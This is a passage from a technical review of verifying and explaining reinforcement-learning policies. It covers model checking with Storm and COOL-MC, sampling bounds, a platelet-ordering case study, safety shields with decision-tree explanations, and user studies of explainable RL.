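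According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), this works better than ordinary predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and so has to allow for every available action. It also handled more problems than listing the states one by one. But the engineer needs the network's weights and a formal model, and must write the predicates by hand. Poorly chosen predicates cause false alarms. For example, if no predicate mentions distance to the charger, the checker groups a robot beside the charger with one too far away to reach it.

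### Certificates that need no step limit

Following regions from step to step becomes less precise over time. A barrier function avoids this by giving each state a number that is negative in every unsafe state. If the agent starts at a positive number and no action takes it from a positive number to a negative one, it stays safe forever. The checker only has to examine single steps, but someone must first find such a function. Researchers often train a second network to represent it, and they then have to verify that network too. Marzari and colleagues remark that this shifts the burden of verification without removing it.

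### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking runs the agent many times and counts how often it violates the property. This works for any network, however large, and for continuous actions or image inputs. It needs a simulator but does not need a list of probabilities.

The number of runs depends on the margin of error ε and on δ, the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside that margin. For N independent runs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits this chance to 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for N gives

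N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Margin of error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

The formula does not include the number of states, so a large model needs no more runs than a small one. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but making the margin ten times as narrow takes a hundred times as many. Testing 20 properties on the same runs takes 33,424 runs for 95% confidence that every estimate is within one percentage point of the true value.

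Hoeffding's inequality gives too wide a margin for rare failures. Farooq and Iqbal ran their drone networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. The inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, above their limit of 1%. An exact calculation for 20 collisions in 10,000 runs gives a range of about 0.12% to 0.31%, well below the limit.

An agent with failure probability p completes N runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, an engineer needs 299 runs without a failure. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

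Each run has to end, so sampling cannot directly check that something never happens over unlimited time. Sampling also averages over starting states, so an agent that always fails from one starting state in a thousand has a failure rate of only 0.1%. The bounds from MOSAIC, by contrast, apply to every starting state.

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) tries to recover some of this detail. It labels sampled runs as safe or unsafe, then derives upper and lower bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour and the region of states where each bound holds with high confidence. It uses the difference between the two regions to make the policy more robust.

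### How large a problem each method can handle

| Work | Networks | Size of the problem | Steps covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross (COOL-MC, 2022) | 4 layers of 512 | 1,771,561 states | No limit | 70 min |
| Akintunde and colleagues | 9 networks, 5 layers of 20 | Continuous | 10 | Up to the 1-hour limit |
| Bacci and Parker (MOSAIC) | 3 layers of 64 | 225,000 regions | 7 | 50 min |
| Bacci and Parker (random policies) | 2 layers of 32 or 64 | 24,184 regions | 6 to 20 | Up to the 3-hour limit |

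The state-by-state method handles much larger networks because it doesn't analyze their internals. For the other methods, the problem gets harder as the network and the number of steps grow. In the 2022 study by Bacci and Parker, the pendulum analysis covered six steps in about 70 minutes, and attempts at greater precision ran out of time.

More recent work has not removed these limits. The 2026 platelet study models a more realistic task than COOL-MC's first tests did, but its model is about the same size as the 11 × 11 collision grid. According to Marzari and colleagues, the most mature tools still check one decision at a time, and only three of the methods in their comparison cover several steps. PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method, handles larger problems by estimating the probability of an unsafe action within a region instead of ruling one out, but it also covers only a single decision.

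Checking only single decisions leaves a serious gap because, as Marzari and colleagues note, a policy can withstand sensor noise at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors add up. In the corridor, even if no single move from a safe position would take the robot into a wall, a slight drift in one direction could eventually bring it there.

### From the model to the world

All the proofs in this section assume that the model is right. Dinh and Holvoet, in *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, show how many assumptions even a simple policy can require. They checked a drone that inspects pylons. Its policy is a table rather than a neural network, and maps 221,184 combinations of 16 variables to actions. Because the drone flies in an open environment, they did not try to model that environment in detail. They first let every variable change freely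 and used the checker to search for a counterexample. If the counterexample was unrealistic or the drone could do nothing about it, they added an assumption to exclude it and ran the checker again.

One property is that the drone always notifies its operator when it has a problem, such as a low battery. It can't do this without a communication link, so the proof assumes that the link never fails completely. The assumption is reasonable, but it means there is no guarantee when the link is lost, which is when the operator is most likely to be worried. Of the five model checkers that Dinh and Holvoet tried, only Alloy and NuSMV could verify every property.

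They also assume that the drone always reads its variables correctly. An engineer can relax this by adding "unknown" as a possible value. COOL-MC has another way to represent poor sensors. If a taxi cannot tell fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 apart, the tool allows any action the network would choose at any of those levels. Storm then calculates the best and worst results.

Cameras make model checking much harder. A model's state might contain the true distance to a pedestrian, but the network receives an image. To compute the network's action in each state, the checker would need the corresponding image, and a pedestrian at 20 metres could appear in countless different images. COOL-MC's James Bond model uses images, but each consists of only 18 pixels and one auxiliary value. VerticalCAS receives height, speed and time as numbers, so its proofs do not cover how the aircraft measures them.

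Checking a region around one image covers small changes to each pixel. This can rule out errors caused by some kinds of noise, but rain or low sun changes many pixels by large amounts. A region large enough to include every such image would also include images that show no pedestrian.

Engineers can instead treat the camera and its software as an unreliable sensor with a measured error rate. Suppose it misses a pedestrian in 5% of images, and the car crashes after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in any given three consecutive images is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But if low sun causes the misses and lasts for all three images, the probability could be as high as 1 in 20. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the model also has to represent what causes the errors and how long they last.

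### Learned models with measured error

When nobody can write down the environment's probabilities, the agent can learn a model from experience. Such a model is useful for verification only if its error is known. Let ε be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states in a single step. Over H steps, the true probability of failure then satisfies

p(world) ≤ p(model) + H × ε

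This bound has the same form as the one Farooq and Iqbal used for their trees, and it becomes useless just as quickly. If a model predicts a 2% risk over 200 steps with an error of 0.001 per step, the true risk could be 22%. To guarantee that the true risk stays below 5%, the error per step would have to be at most 0.00015. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a single transition probability that precisely would take about 82 million observations, while about 2,050 runs in the real environment would estimate the risk itself to within three percentage points.

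Testing the agent directly therefore takes much less work if the engineer has one policy and one question, and can accept failures during testing. A learned model is more useful when failures are unacceptable, because the engineer can use it to check a new policy before the agent acts on it.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, says that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data keep coming from the same situations. A learning agent breaks this assumption whenever its policy changes. In his example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it, so a small average error in the corridor is no evidence that this prediction is right.

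Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for different parts of the environment and updating it while the agent works, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. He also suggests keeping every model that fits the data and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. For now, an operator can apply the idea more crudely by keeping the robot out of areas where it has collected little data.

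## Explanations computed with a model checker

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) points out that a model checker's verdict alone is of limited use because it doesn't explain the system's behaviour in a way people can follow. But engineers can also use a model checker to find explanations, starting with the counterexample it returns when a property fails.

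### When one run is enough

A single run in which an event happens refutes the property that the event never happens. The two-step run with the silent pilot and the three-second VerticalCAS encounter were counterexamples of this kind.

A single run can still be hard to read if it lists many variables at every step. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a tool that finds which values in a run caused the failure. The tool is part of RuleBase, IBM's platform for checking hardware designs. It needs only the run and the property, so engineers can also use it on simulation runs. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 13 participants at Bosch rated raw model-checker output and then an explained counterexample. All of them agreed at least somewhat that the explanation could save time, though this was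 their opinion, not a measurement.

When a property holds, there is no counterexample, but some checkers return a certificate instead. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a certificate as evidence that others can check independently. It is a reason to believe the verdict, but an operator may learn little about the agent from it.

### When a counterexample needs many runs

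A limit on a probability is harder to refute because a single route may not be enough to exceed it. Suppose the four-state agent's probability of reaching the empty state must be at most 0.1. Under the a0 policy, this probability is 0.14, all of it from the route through state 1, so that route alone is a counterexample. Under the a1 policy with a limit of 0.65, the direct route has a probability of 0.6 and the route through state 1 has 0.08, so the counterexample has to include both to exceed the limit.

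Loops make the set much larger. In an example by Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, a system goes left with probability 0.4 or right with probability 0.6. On either side it enters a loop, and when it leaves the loop it fails. At each step it leaves the left loop with probability 0.5 and the right loop with probability 0.01. Runs that differ only in the number of extra loops count separately:

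| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Left, no extra loops | 0.2 |
| Left, one extra loop | 0.1 |
| Left, two extra loops | 0.05 |
| Right, no extra loops | 0.006 |
| Right, one extra loop | 0.0059 |

The system always fails eventually. Showing that its failure probability exceeds 0.5 takes at least 26 runs, 6 on the left and 20 on the right. Showing that it exceeds 0.9 takes 188 runs, and no finite number of runs can show that it equals 1.

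The list is also misleading. The six most probable runs all go left, but 60% of failures happen on the right, so repairing the left side cannot bring the risk below 0.6. Andrés and colleagues solve this by treating each loop as a single step, which leaves two entries, right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4.

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, use a shortest-path algorithm to find the most probable failing run. They give each step with probability p the length −ln p, so adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and the shortest path is the most probable run. The algorithm then adds the next shortest paths until the total probability exceeds the limit. In *Representing PCTL counterexamples* (2008), Damman warns that the number of paths may grow exponentially in practice.

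A more readable alternative is to point to the part of the model that causes the violation. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013), in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, look for the smallest set of commands that is enough to break the limit, and then remove any outcomes that don't contribute. For the a0 policy and a limit of 0.1, this leaves two shortened commands:

`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1);`

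`[a0] s=1 -> 0.2:(s'=3);`

To meet the limit, an engineer has to change at least one of these commands. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm can produce such counterexamples. The counterexamples are less helpful for a neural policy because the commands describe the environment. They can show which actions lead to failure, but not why the network chooses those actions.

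### The blood bank's ordering agent

Gross goes further in his 2026 platelet study by combining a model checker with several explanation methods. The agent orders platelets, which last only about five days, for a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. The bank supplies about 144 platelet pools a week, and each unit in the model represents four pools.

Each day has two steps. In the first, the agent orders between 0 and 30 units, but stock and order together cannot exceed 30. It cannot order at weekends. In the second, random demand arrives and the blood bank issues its oldest units first. It then discards expired units, and the new order arrives for the next morning. In training, the agent received a penalty of 5 for each unit it could not supply and 1 for each unit that expired. Its eight inputs are the day, the pending order, the step of the day and the number of units with one, two, three,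 four and five days left.

Gross asked Storm three main questions about the trained policy:

| Query | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P=?(◇≤200 empty) | Stock falls to zero within 200 steps | 0.029 |
| P=?(◇≤200 full) | Stock reaches 30 units within 200 steps | 0.0105 |
| P=?(stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty) | Stock falls to zero without ever having been between 1 and 4 | 0.015 |

Each day takes two steps, so 200 steps are 100 days. If the risk stays constant over time, a 2.9% chance of a stockout in 100 days means about a 10% chance in a year.

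The labels "empty" and "full" only roughly correspond to shortage and waste. Gross uses full stock as a sign of potential waste, but units can also expire when the shelves are half empty. The "empty" label misses many shortages. Suppose the blood bank has 5 units on Wednesday, hospitals need 8, and an order for 10 is on its way. The blood bank falls 3 units short, but as Gross describes the model, the order arrives before the next state, so that state has a stock of 10. The model can label a state "empty" only if no order was pending, as at weekends. The 2.9% is exact for the property Gross checked, but the probability of failing to meet demand could be much higher.

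### Stockouts without a warning

The third query in the table measures how likely stock is to run out without warning. It uses "until" to select the runs in which stock stays at 5 units or more until it falls to zero, which means it drops from an apparently adequate level to nothing in a single day. These runs have a probability of 1.5%, about half of the 2.9% total. Gross concludes that the operator gets advance notice in the other half.

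That may be too optimistic. The other half includes runs in which stock fell below 5, recovered, and then weeks later dropped to zero in one day. The earlier dip would not have helped anyone prevent the stockout. Even a timely warning at the weekend would come too late for an order, so the operator would have to find platelets elsewhere.

Five units is also a low threshold. Sunday demand averages 3.25 units, so a stock of 5 on Sunday morning has a 23% chance of running out by Monday even if nothing expires. For a stock of 10, the chance is 0.2%. An engineer could repeat the query with different thresholds to find one that gives useful warnings without too many false alarms.

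### Removing an input and checking again

The queries describe the policy's behaviour but not what it depends on. To find that out, Gross removes one of the network's inputs by setting all the weights that lead from it to zero. COOL-MC then rebuilds the induced chain, since the altered policy may reach different states, and Storm repeats the query. The difference between the two results is the effect of the input on the risk:

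| Input removed | Stockout risk | Full-stock risk |
|---|---|---|
| Units with five days left | Up 1,048%, to about 33% | Down 3% |
| Units with four days left | Up 883%, to about 29% | Up 22% |
| Units with one day left | Slightly lower | Up 37% |
| Pending order | No change | No change |

Removing the day of the week also slightly lowered the stockout risk. Gross attributes such improvements to minor noise in the agent's decisions.

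The changes in risk are exact for the model, which is an advantage over methods that measure only how much the network's output changes, but they are easy to overinterpret. Removing the count of five-day units has the same effect as always setting it to zero, as if the agent had none. Stockouts became more than eleven times as likely, though one would expect a sensible agent to order more and run out less often. The policy therefore depends heavily on this input, but the result doesn't show that it uses the input well.

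Gross suggests that removing the pending order has no effect because the agent has learned to infer what it needs from the stock. But each order arrives before the agent places the next one, so this input is presumably zero whenever the agent makes a decision, which may be a simpler explanation.

### Labelling states with explanations

Gross also labels the chain's states with explanations, which he can then query with Storm. For one set of labels, he shuffles the values of one input at a time across the agent's observations and checks how often the agent's action changes. He labels each state with the input whose shuffling most often changes the action there.

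An engineer can then ask for the probability that the agent reaches a Friday on which the day of the week is not its most important input. Friday matters because it is the last chance to order before the weekend. This query covers every Friday the agent can reach, whereas a saliency map could show what affects the agent on one Friday.

The accuracy of the labels depends on the method that produces them. On average, the agent takes about 9.5 steps to reach a state where the method labels the pending order as the most important input, even though removing that input never affected either risk. Some of these labels may come from the second step of the day, when the pending order varies but the agent has nothing to decide.

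A simpler set of labels records the agent's action in each state, which lets Storm calculate the probability that the agent ever orders nothing on a Monday, or the expected time until it first orders a certain amount. The agent uses most order sizes fairly soon, but takes about 400 million steps on average to first order 19 units. At two steps a day, that is roughly 550,000 years, so nobody would find this behaviour by watching the agent.

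For seven order sizes the expected time is infinite, and Gross says that the agent never chooses them, though his discussion says six. An infinite expected time does not prove that something never happens. In the four-state model, the a0 policy reaches the goal in 86% of runs, but the expected time to reach it is infinite because the other 14% never do. An engineer can prove that the agent never places a certain order by checking that the probability of it ever doing so is zero.

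The same approach works in other fields. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* applies it to a model based on about 17,000 patient records, and Gross has used COOL-MC to study the maintenance of a network of bridges.

### Replacing an action and checking again

Gross also tests a counterfactual across the whole policy instead of in a single state. He replaces every order of 14 units with an order of 6 and reruns the queries in Storm. The change affects 11.8% of the reachable states, but the stockout risk falls only from 2.9% to 2.87% and the full-stock risk from 1.05% to 1.03%.

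Gross concludes that the agent orders 14 units when it has enough stock to manage with fewer. But the agent may not spend 11.8% of its time in these 11.8% of states. If it rarely visits them, changing its orders there would have little effect even if stock were low. Storm could settle this by calculating how often the agent visits these states and how much stock it has when it does.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, use replacement to repair a policy. Their agent is a robot that cleans rooms and has to recharge its battery. COOL-MC finds each state in which the robot's action can lead directly to a failure. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then explains the mistake and proposes another action, and Storm checks the changed policy. For comparison, Gross and Spieker also tried simply using the network's second choice:

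| Failure | Original policy | Language model, given a description in words | Language model, given PRISM code | Network's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charges wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changes rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idles wrongly | 0.023 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

The second check showed that two of the repairs made the policy worse. An engineer can thus use a language model's suggestions without trusting them, as long as the checker tests every change. But the check covers only the action, so a repair can succeed even if its explanation is wrong. Gross and Spieker reviewed 44 of the explanations for running out of energy and judged about three quarters of them correct.

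The method changes only the last action before a failure. If a robot is far from its charger with an almost empty battery, the real mistake may have been many steps earlier.

### A verified policy can still be poor

The platelet policy meets Gross's example requirement of a stockout risk of at most 5% over 200 steps. The full model was small enough for Storm to calculate the lowest risk any policy could achieve, about 3 in 10 billion. The agent's risk is roughly 90 million times as high.

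The proof is still correct, because it only compares the policy with the limit the engineer chose, but a poor policy can pass if that limit is generous. On the frozen lake, an 18% risk of falling in was the lowest any policy could achieve, while here 2.9% is very far above the minimum. An engineer who reports a policy's risk should therefore also report the lowest possible risk, if the model is small enough to calculate it.

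This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, which had to avoid waste as well as stockouts. The policy that achieves the minimum only has to avoid stockouts, so it may waste a lot of platelets. Similarly, the lowest possible risk of full stock is zero, but an agent could achieve that by ordering very little.

Even so, the agent could probably do much better without wasting much more blood. Weekend demand averages 5 units. If the blood bank had 15 fresh units every Saturday morning, it would run out before Monday on only about one weekend in 4,400. Over 100 days, the probability of this happening would be about 0.3%. Most of the remaining units would be used before they expired, since they would last until Wednesday and demand from Monday to Wednesday averages 19.5 units.

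### The risk of a state and of an action

An engineer can also use the calculated risks to build a shield, which restricts the agent while it works. The shield blocks actions whose risk of breaking a safety property is too high. It is usually a large table of the allowed actions in each state, so an operator can see that it blocked an action but not why. The decision trees of Rieder and colleagues are meant to explain the reason.

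They define the risk of a state as the lowest probability, over all policies, of violating the safety property within the next h steps. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum is over all possible next states s′. Both definitions assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In the four-state model with no limit on the number of steps, the risks are the failure probabilities: 0.2 for state 1, 0.14 for a0 and 0.68 for a1.

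The user sets a threshold for acceptable risk, which divides the states into four categories:

- **Safe:** every action is within the threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the threshold, but the agent has not yet violated the property.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already violated the property.

In safe and critical states, the shield allows every action within the threshold. In dangerous states it allows only the action with the lowest risk.

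The categories depend on the threshold as well as on the state:

| Threshold | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 0.15 | Critical | Dangerous |
| 0.20 | Critical | Safe |
| 0.70 | Safe | Safe |

With a threshold of 0.2, state 1 counts as "safe" even though the agent fails from there one time in five. An operator who doesn't know the threshold could easily misunderstand the word.

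These risks come from the model rather than the agent's value estimates, so they can reveal a danger the agent never learned about.

A threshold above zero does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of falling into a hole each time it takes the path beside it, and can always return to safe ground if it doesn't fall. A shield with a threshold of 7.5% allows the agent to take this path every time. Over 20 trips, the agent has a 64% chance of falling in. To find the actual risk, an engineer has to check the agent and the shield together.

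### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their method with a vehicle at position 3 and an object at position 7. The shield doesn't allow the vehicle to keep its speed, and the operator asks why.

The Level 1 tree sorts all states into the four categories. It classifies this state as critical because the distance to the object is between 3 and 10 metres. Engineers build the tree before the agent starts work.

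The Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield allows in the group of states that the operator reached at Level 1. In this case only braking is safe, because the object is less than 5 metres away. The tree also gives the operator a counterfactual: if the object were farther away, keeping the same speed would be safe too.

The Level 3 tree shows what could happen if the vehicle took the blocked action. If it kept its speed, it would be at position 5 after one step, and even if it braked from then on, it would still reach the object within two more steps.

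The Level 3 tree is a counterexample to the claim that the blocked action is safe enough. The method uses an algorithm by Han and Katoen to collect the most probable runs that end in an unsafe state until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In the braking example, one run is enough. On a slippery frozen lake, the tree for one blocked move combines several runs with a total probability of 0.08, just above the threshold of 0.075. The tree assumes the safest possible actions after the blocked one, so an operator cannot argue that more careful driving would have avoided the accident.

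### Tree sizes and shield sizes

Rieder and colleagues measured how easy an explanation is to understand by the number of nodes in its tree. They compared their trees with the shield's table and with a single tree that represents the whole shield:

| Task | Entries in the shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Average Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
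| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The large reduction in size from the shield's table is not very informative, since nobody would read a table of 232,216 entries. Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps a lot in the two tasks with variable speed, but very little in those with fixed speed. Some trees are also much larger than the average. In the two-lane task with variable speed, for example, one Level 2 tree has 81 nodes while the others are small. For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of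 36 for Level 2.

Unlike surrogates for neural networks, the Level 1 trees put every state of the model in its correct category. They are small partly because the researchers supplied useful quantities to test, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the distance needed for braking. The researchers say that a test for a few special cases would drastically shrink the tree for the largest highway task, but writing it would take more knowledge of the task.

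No people took part in the evaluation, so it is not known whether operators understand the trees or predict the vehicle's behavior better with them. Rieder and colleagues suggest a user study as future work.

### Choices that the shield leaves to the agent

The trees explain the shield but not the learned policy. When the shield allows only braking, the trees fully explain why the vehicle brakes. At 6 metres from the object, the vehicle may brake or keep its speed, and the trees do not show which it will choose or why. In safe states the shield allows every action, so the operator learns nothing from the trees about the agent's choice. To predict the vehicle's behaviour in ordinary traffic, the operator still needs a summary or another explanation of the policy itself.

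Any mistakes in the model also carry over to the trees. In the three-lane task with variable speed, the shielded agent crashed a few times during training, even though the highway shields had a threshold of zero, which should rule out collisions. Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. If an operator had asked about the action that led to such a crash, the Level 2 tree could have listed it as safe.

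## What tests with people show

Several research groups have tested what people can do after seeing an explanation of a learned policy, though Rieder and colleagues did not test their trees with people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have also tested whether people can read the kind of formal statement that a model checker proves.

### Measures and what they leave open

| Measure | What the participant does | What a good score leaves open |
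|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says what the agent will do next | Whether the participant would recognise the action as a mistake |
| Description | Explains the agent's strategy in words | Whether the participant can apply it to a new situation |
| Choice | Picks the better of two agents | When to take over from the better one |
| Fault detection | Finds a flaw in the policy | How many other flaws the participant missed |
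| Reliance | Accepts or overrules the agent's decisions | Whether the participant had a good reason |
| Workload | Works against a clock, or rates the effort | Whether the participant took in the explanation |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation | Whether the participant understood the agent |

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when people choose between two agents and 25% when they predict which of four moves an agent will make.

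Experimenters who measure reliance have to report separately how often people accept the agent's right decisions and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 decisions, and overruling it turns a wrong decision into a right one and vice versa. An operator who accepts everything gets 90 good outcomes. An operator who accepts 95% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones gets 91.5 on average. The totals are almost the same, but the first operator accepts all ten wrong decisions and the second accepts only four.

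Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but people who rate an explanation are judging their own understanding, and they can be wrong about it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, cite a review of experiments on explainable AI that found very poor performance even where people reported more understanding and trust. They also cite research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. It led to more appropriate reliance but worse ratings, so a designer who went by the ratings would have rejected it.

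### Judging agents from clips

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different numbers of games to give them different levels of skill, then asked participants to pick the better of two agents from a summary of each. In the first experiment, 40 people each made nine choices, covering every pair of agents with summaries that showed important moments, random moments, or the first clips from the agent's games. The second, with 48 other people, compared the basic algorithm, its more varied version HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and random moments. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) describe the results.

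Clips of important moments did significantly better than the first clips or random ones. The varied version helped further in the hardest comparison, between the two agents closest in skill, although Huber and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which pair that was. The experiments show that a few well-chosen clips help people rank agents, but not that viewers could predict what the better agent would do.

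Huber and colleagues then ran their own study with 133 Mechanical Turk workers, using three agents that differed in their rewards rather than in how long they had trained. One learned from the normal game score, one received reward only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Half the participants saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and half saw random clips. Within each half, some also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

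Participants selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. For the power-pellet agent, choosing the pellets or Pac-Man earned a point, and choosing any other object lost one. People who saw the important moments scored significantly higher than those who saw random ones, with or without saliency maps. The maps made no significant difference to this score or to satisfaction.

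This may have been a fault of these particular maps. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the maps depended too little on the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. The maps could therefore do little to show why the agent preferred one action to another. The tests by Atrey and colleagues give a separate reason to expect little from saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the result as a reason for combining summaries with reward decomposition instead.

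The answer key is also a weakness, because two of the researchers who had trained the agents decided in advance which objects were correct. If an agent had learned something its trainers did not intend, a participant who noticed it would have lost points.

The study also tested "appropriate trust" by asking participants to choose which of two agents should play on their behalf, with ten cents for a correct answer. This is closer to a decision than a questionnaire is, but it only tests whether people can choose between agents. They may still not know when to take over from one, as a passenger in a self-driving car might need to.

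### Causal explanations and prediction

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested prediction directly. Their agent plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions. The researchers draw a graph of which quantities influence which others, and the method learns the strength of each influence while the agent trains. To explain an action, the method follows the graph from the action to the reward. For example, its explanation for why the agent did not build barracks is that it is better to build a supply depot to have more depots, since the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation comes from comparing the one depot the agent has with the three that the graph's equations imply it would have before barracks became the better choice.

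The 120 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. One group received no explanations, and another received simpler explanations that named the variables an action was likely to increase. The last two groups received causal explanations, one short and the other detailed.

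| Explanation | Average correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Relevant variables | 4.5 |
| Causal, detailed | 5.1 |
| Causal, short | 5.5 |

Only the short causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation. They led to a little over one more correct prediction out of eight, with an uncertainty range of about a quarter of a prediction to two. The detailed version, which added finer-grained actions to the graph, if anything helped less.

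People took in only part of what the graph contained. In a separate test without people, the learned equations predicted the StarCraft agent's next action 94.7% of the time, while participants given the short explanations did so about 68% of the time. The two tests used different situations, so the comparison is rough. The equations were much less accurate in other tasks. They predicted a simulated walking robot's actions only 57% of the time, so an explanation built on them could hardly have taught anyone to predict that robot well.

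The short causal explanations improved participants' predictions, but in the questionnaires, people who received them did not report significantly better understanding than people who received no explanation. A study that measured only self-reported understanding would have missed the improvement. Participants did rate the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the ones about relevant variables, but trust did not differ significantly.

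### Better descriptions, uneven predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, brought 124 people into a laboratory at Oregon State University for two-hour sessions. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack an object in one of the map's four quadrants at each decision. One group saw only the agent's moves and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the value of each action by type of reward, and a fourth saw both.

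Participants predicted the agent's move at each of 14 decisions before seeing the move and its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The benefit of the reward bars was clearer than that of the saliency maps, whose separate effect could have been due to chance. People also learned different things from each. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaves differently when it is about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

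The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its values while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and it kept predicting these penalties after the random moves stopped. Eight of the about 62 participants who saw the bars pointed this out, and no one who hadn't seen them did. That is encouraging for people with no training in AI, but most of those who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

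The predictions were much less favourable:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing.
- At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best.

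Anderson and colleagues attribute the last pattern to too much information. One participant who had both explanations reasoned at length about the agent's health and about friends and enemies, and chose the wrong target, while someone without explanations picked the enemy with the lowest health and was right. The pattern is weak evidence, because even if the four groups were ranked at random for each decision, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in three or more of the 14 decisions.

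The timing supports their interpretation better. At every decision, people with both explanations spent more extra time than the other two groups combined. They also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for all the other groups combined, although the limit was 8 minutes for most decisions.

No group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the session. A person can therefore describe an agent's aims well and still not know what it will do next. For example, everyone who saw only reward bars got one decision wrong, because the right answer depended on how much weight the agent gave its own health, which the saliency maps showed.

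*CausalXRL* (2026) describes a study with a harder prediction task. Participants see a strategy-game board with, for example, one base and eight workers on the agent's side. They choose among eight plans for countering an enemy that is about to build heavy units, so a random guess would be right one time in eight. The control group can look back at earlier states of the game, while the other group sees small causal models of the agent's behaviour instead. Operators can usually consult some history, so this is a fairer comparison than giving the control group no information. However, the study tests the history and the causal models only as alternatives, and a real operator would probably want both.

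### Reading a specification

People also have to understand what a model checker has proved and judge whether the specification expresses what they want. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who says that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. The air-taxi team's misplaced parentheses were a small example.

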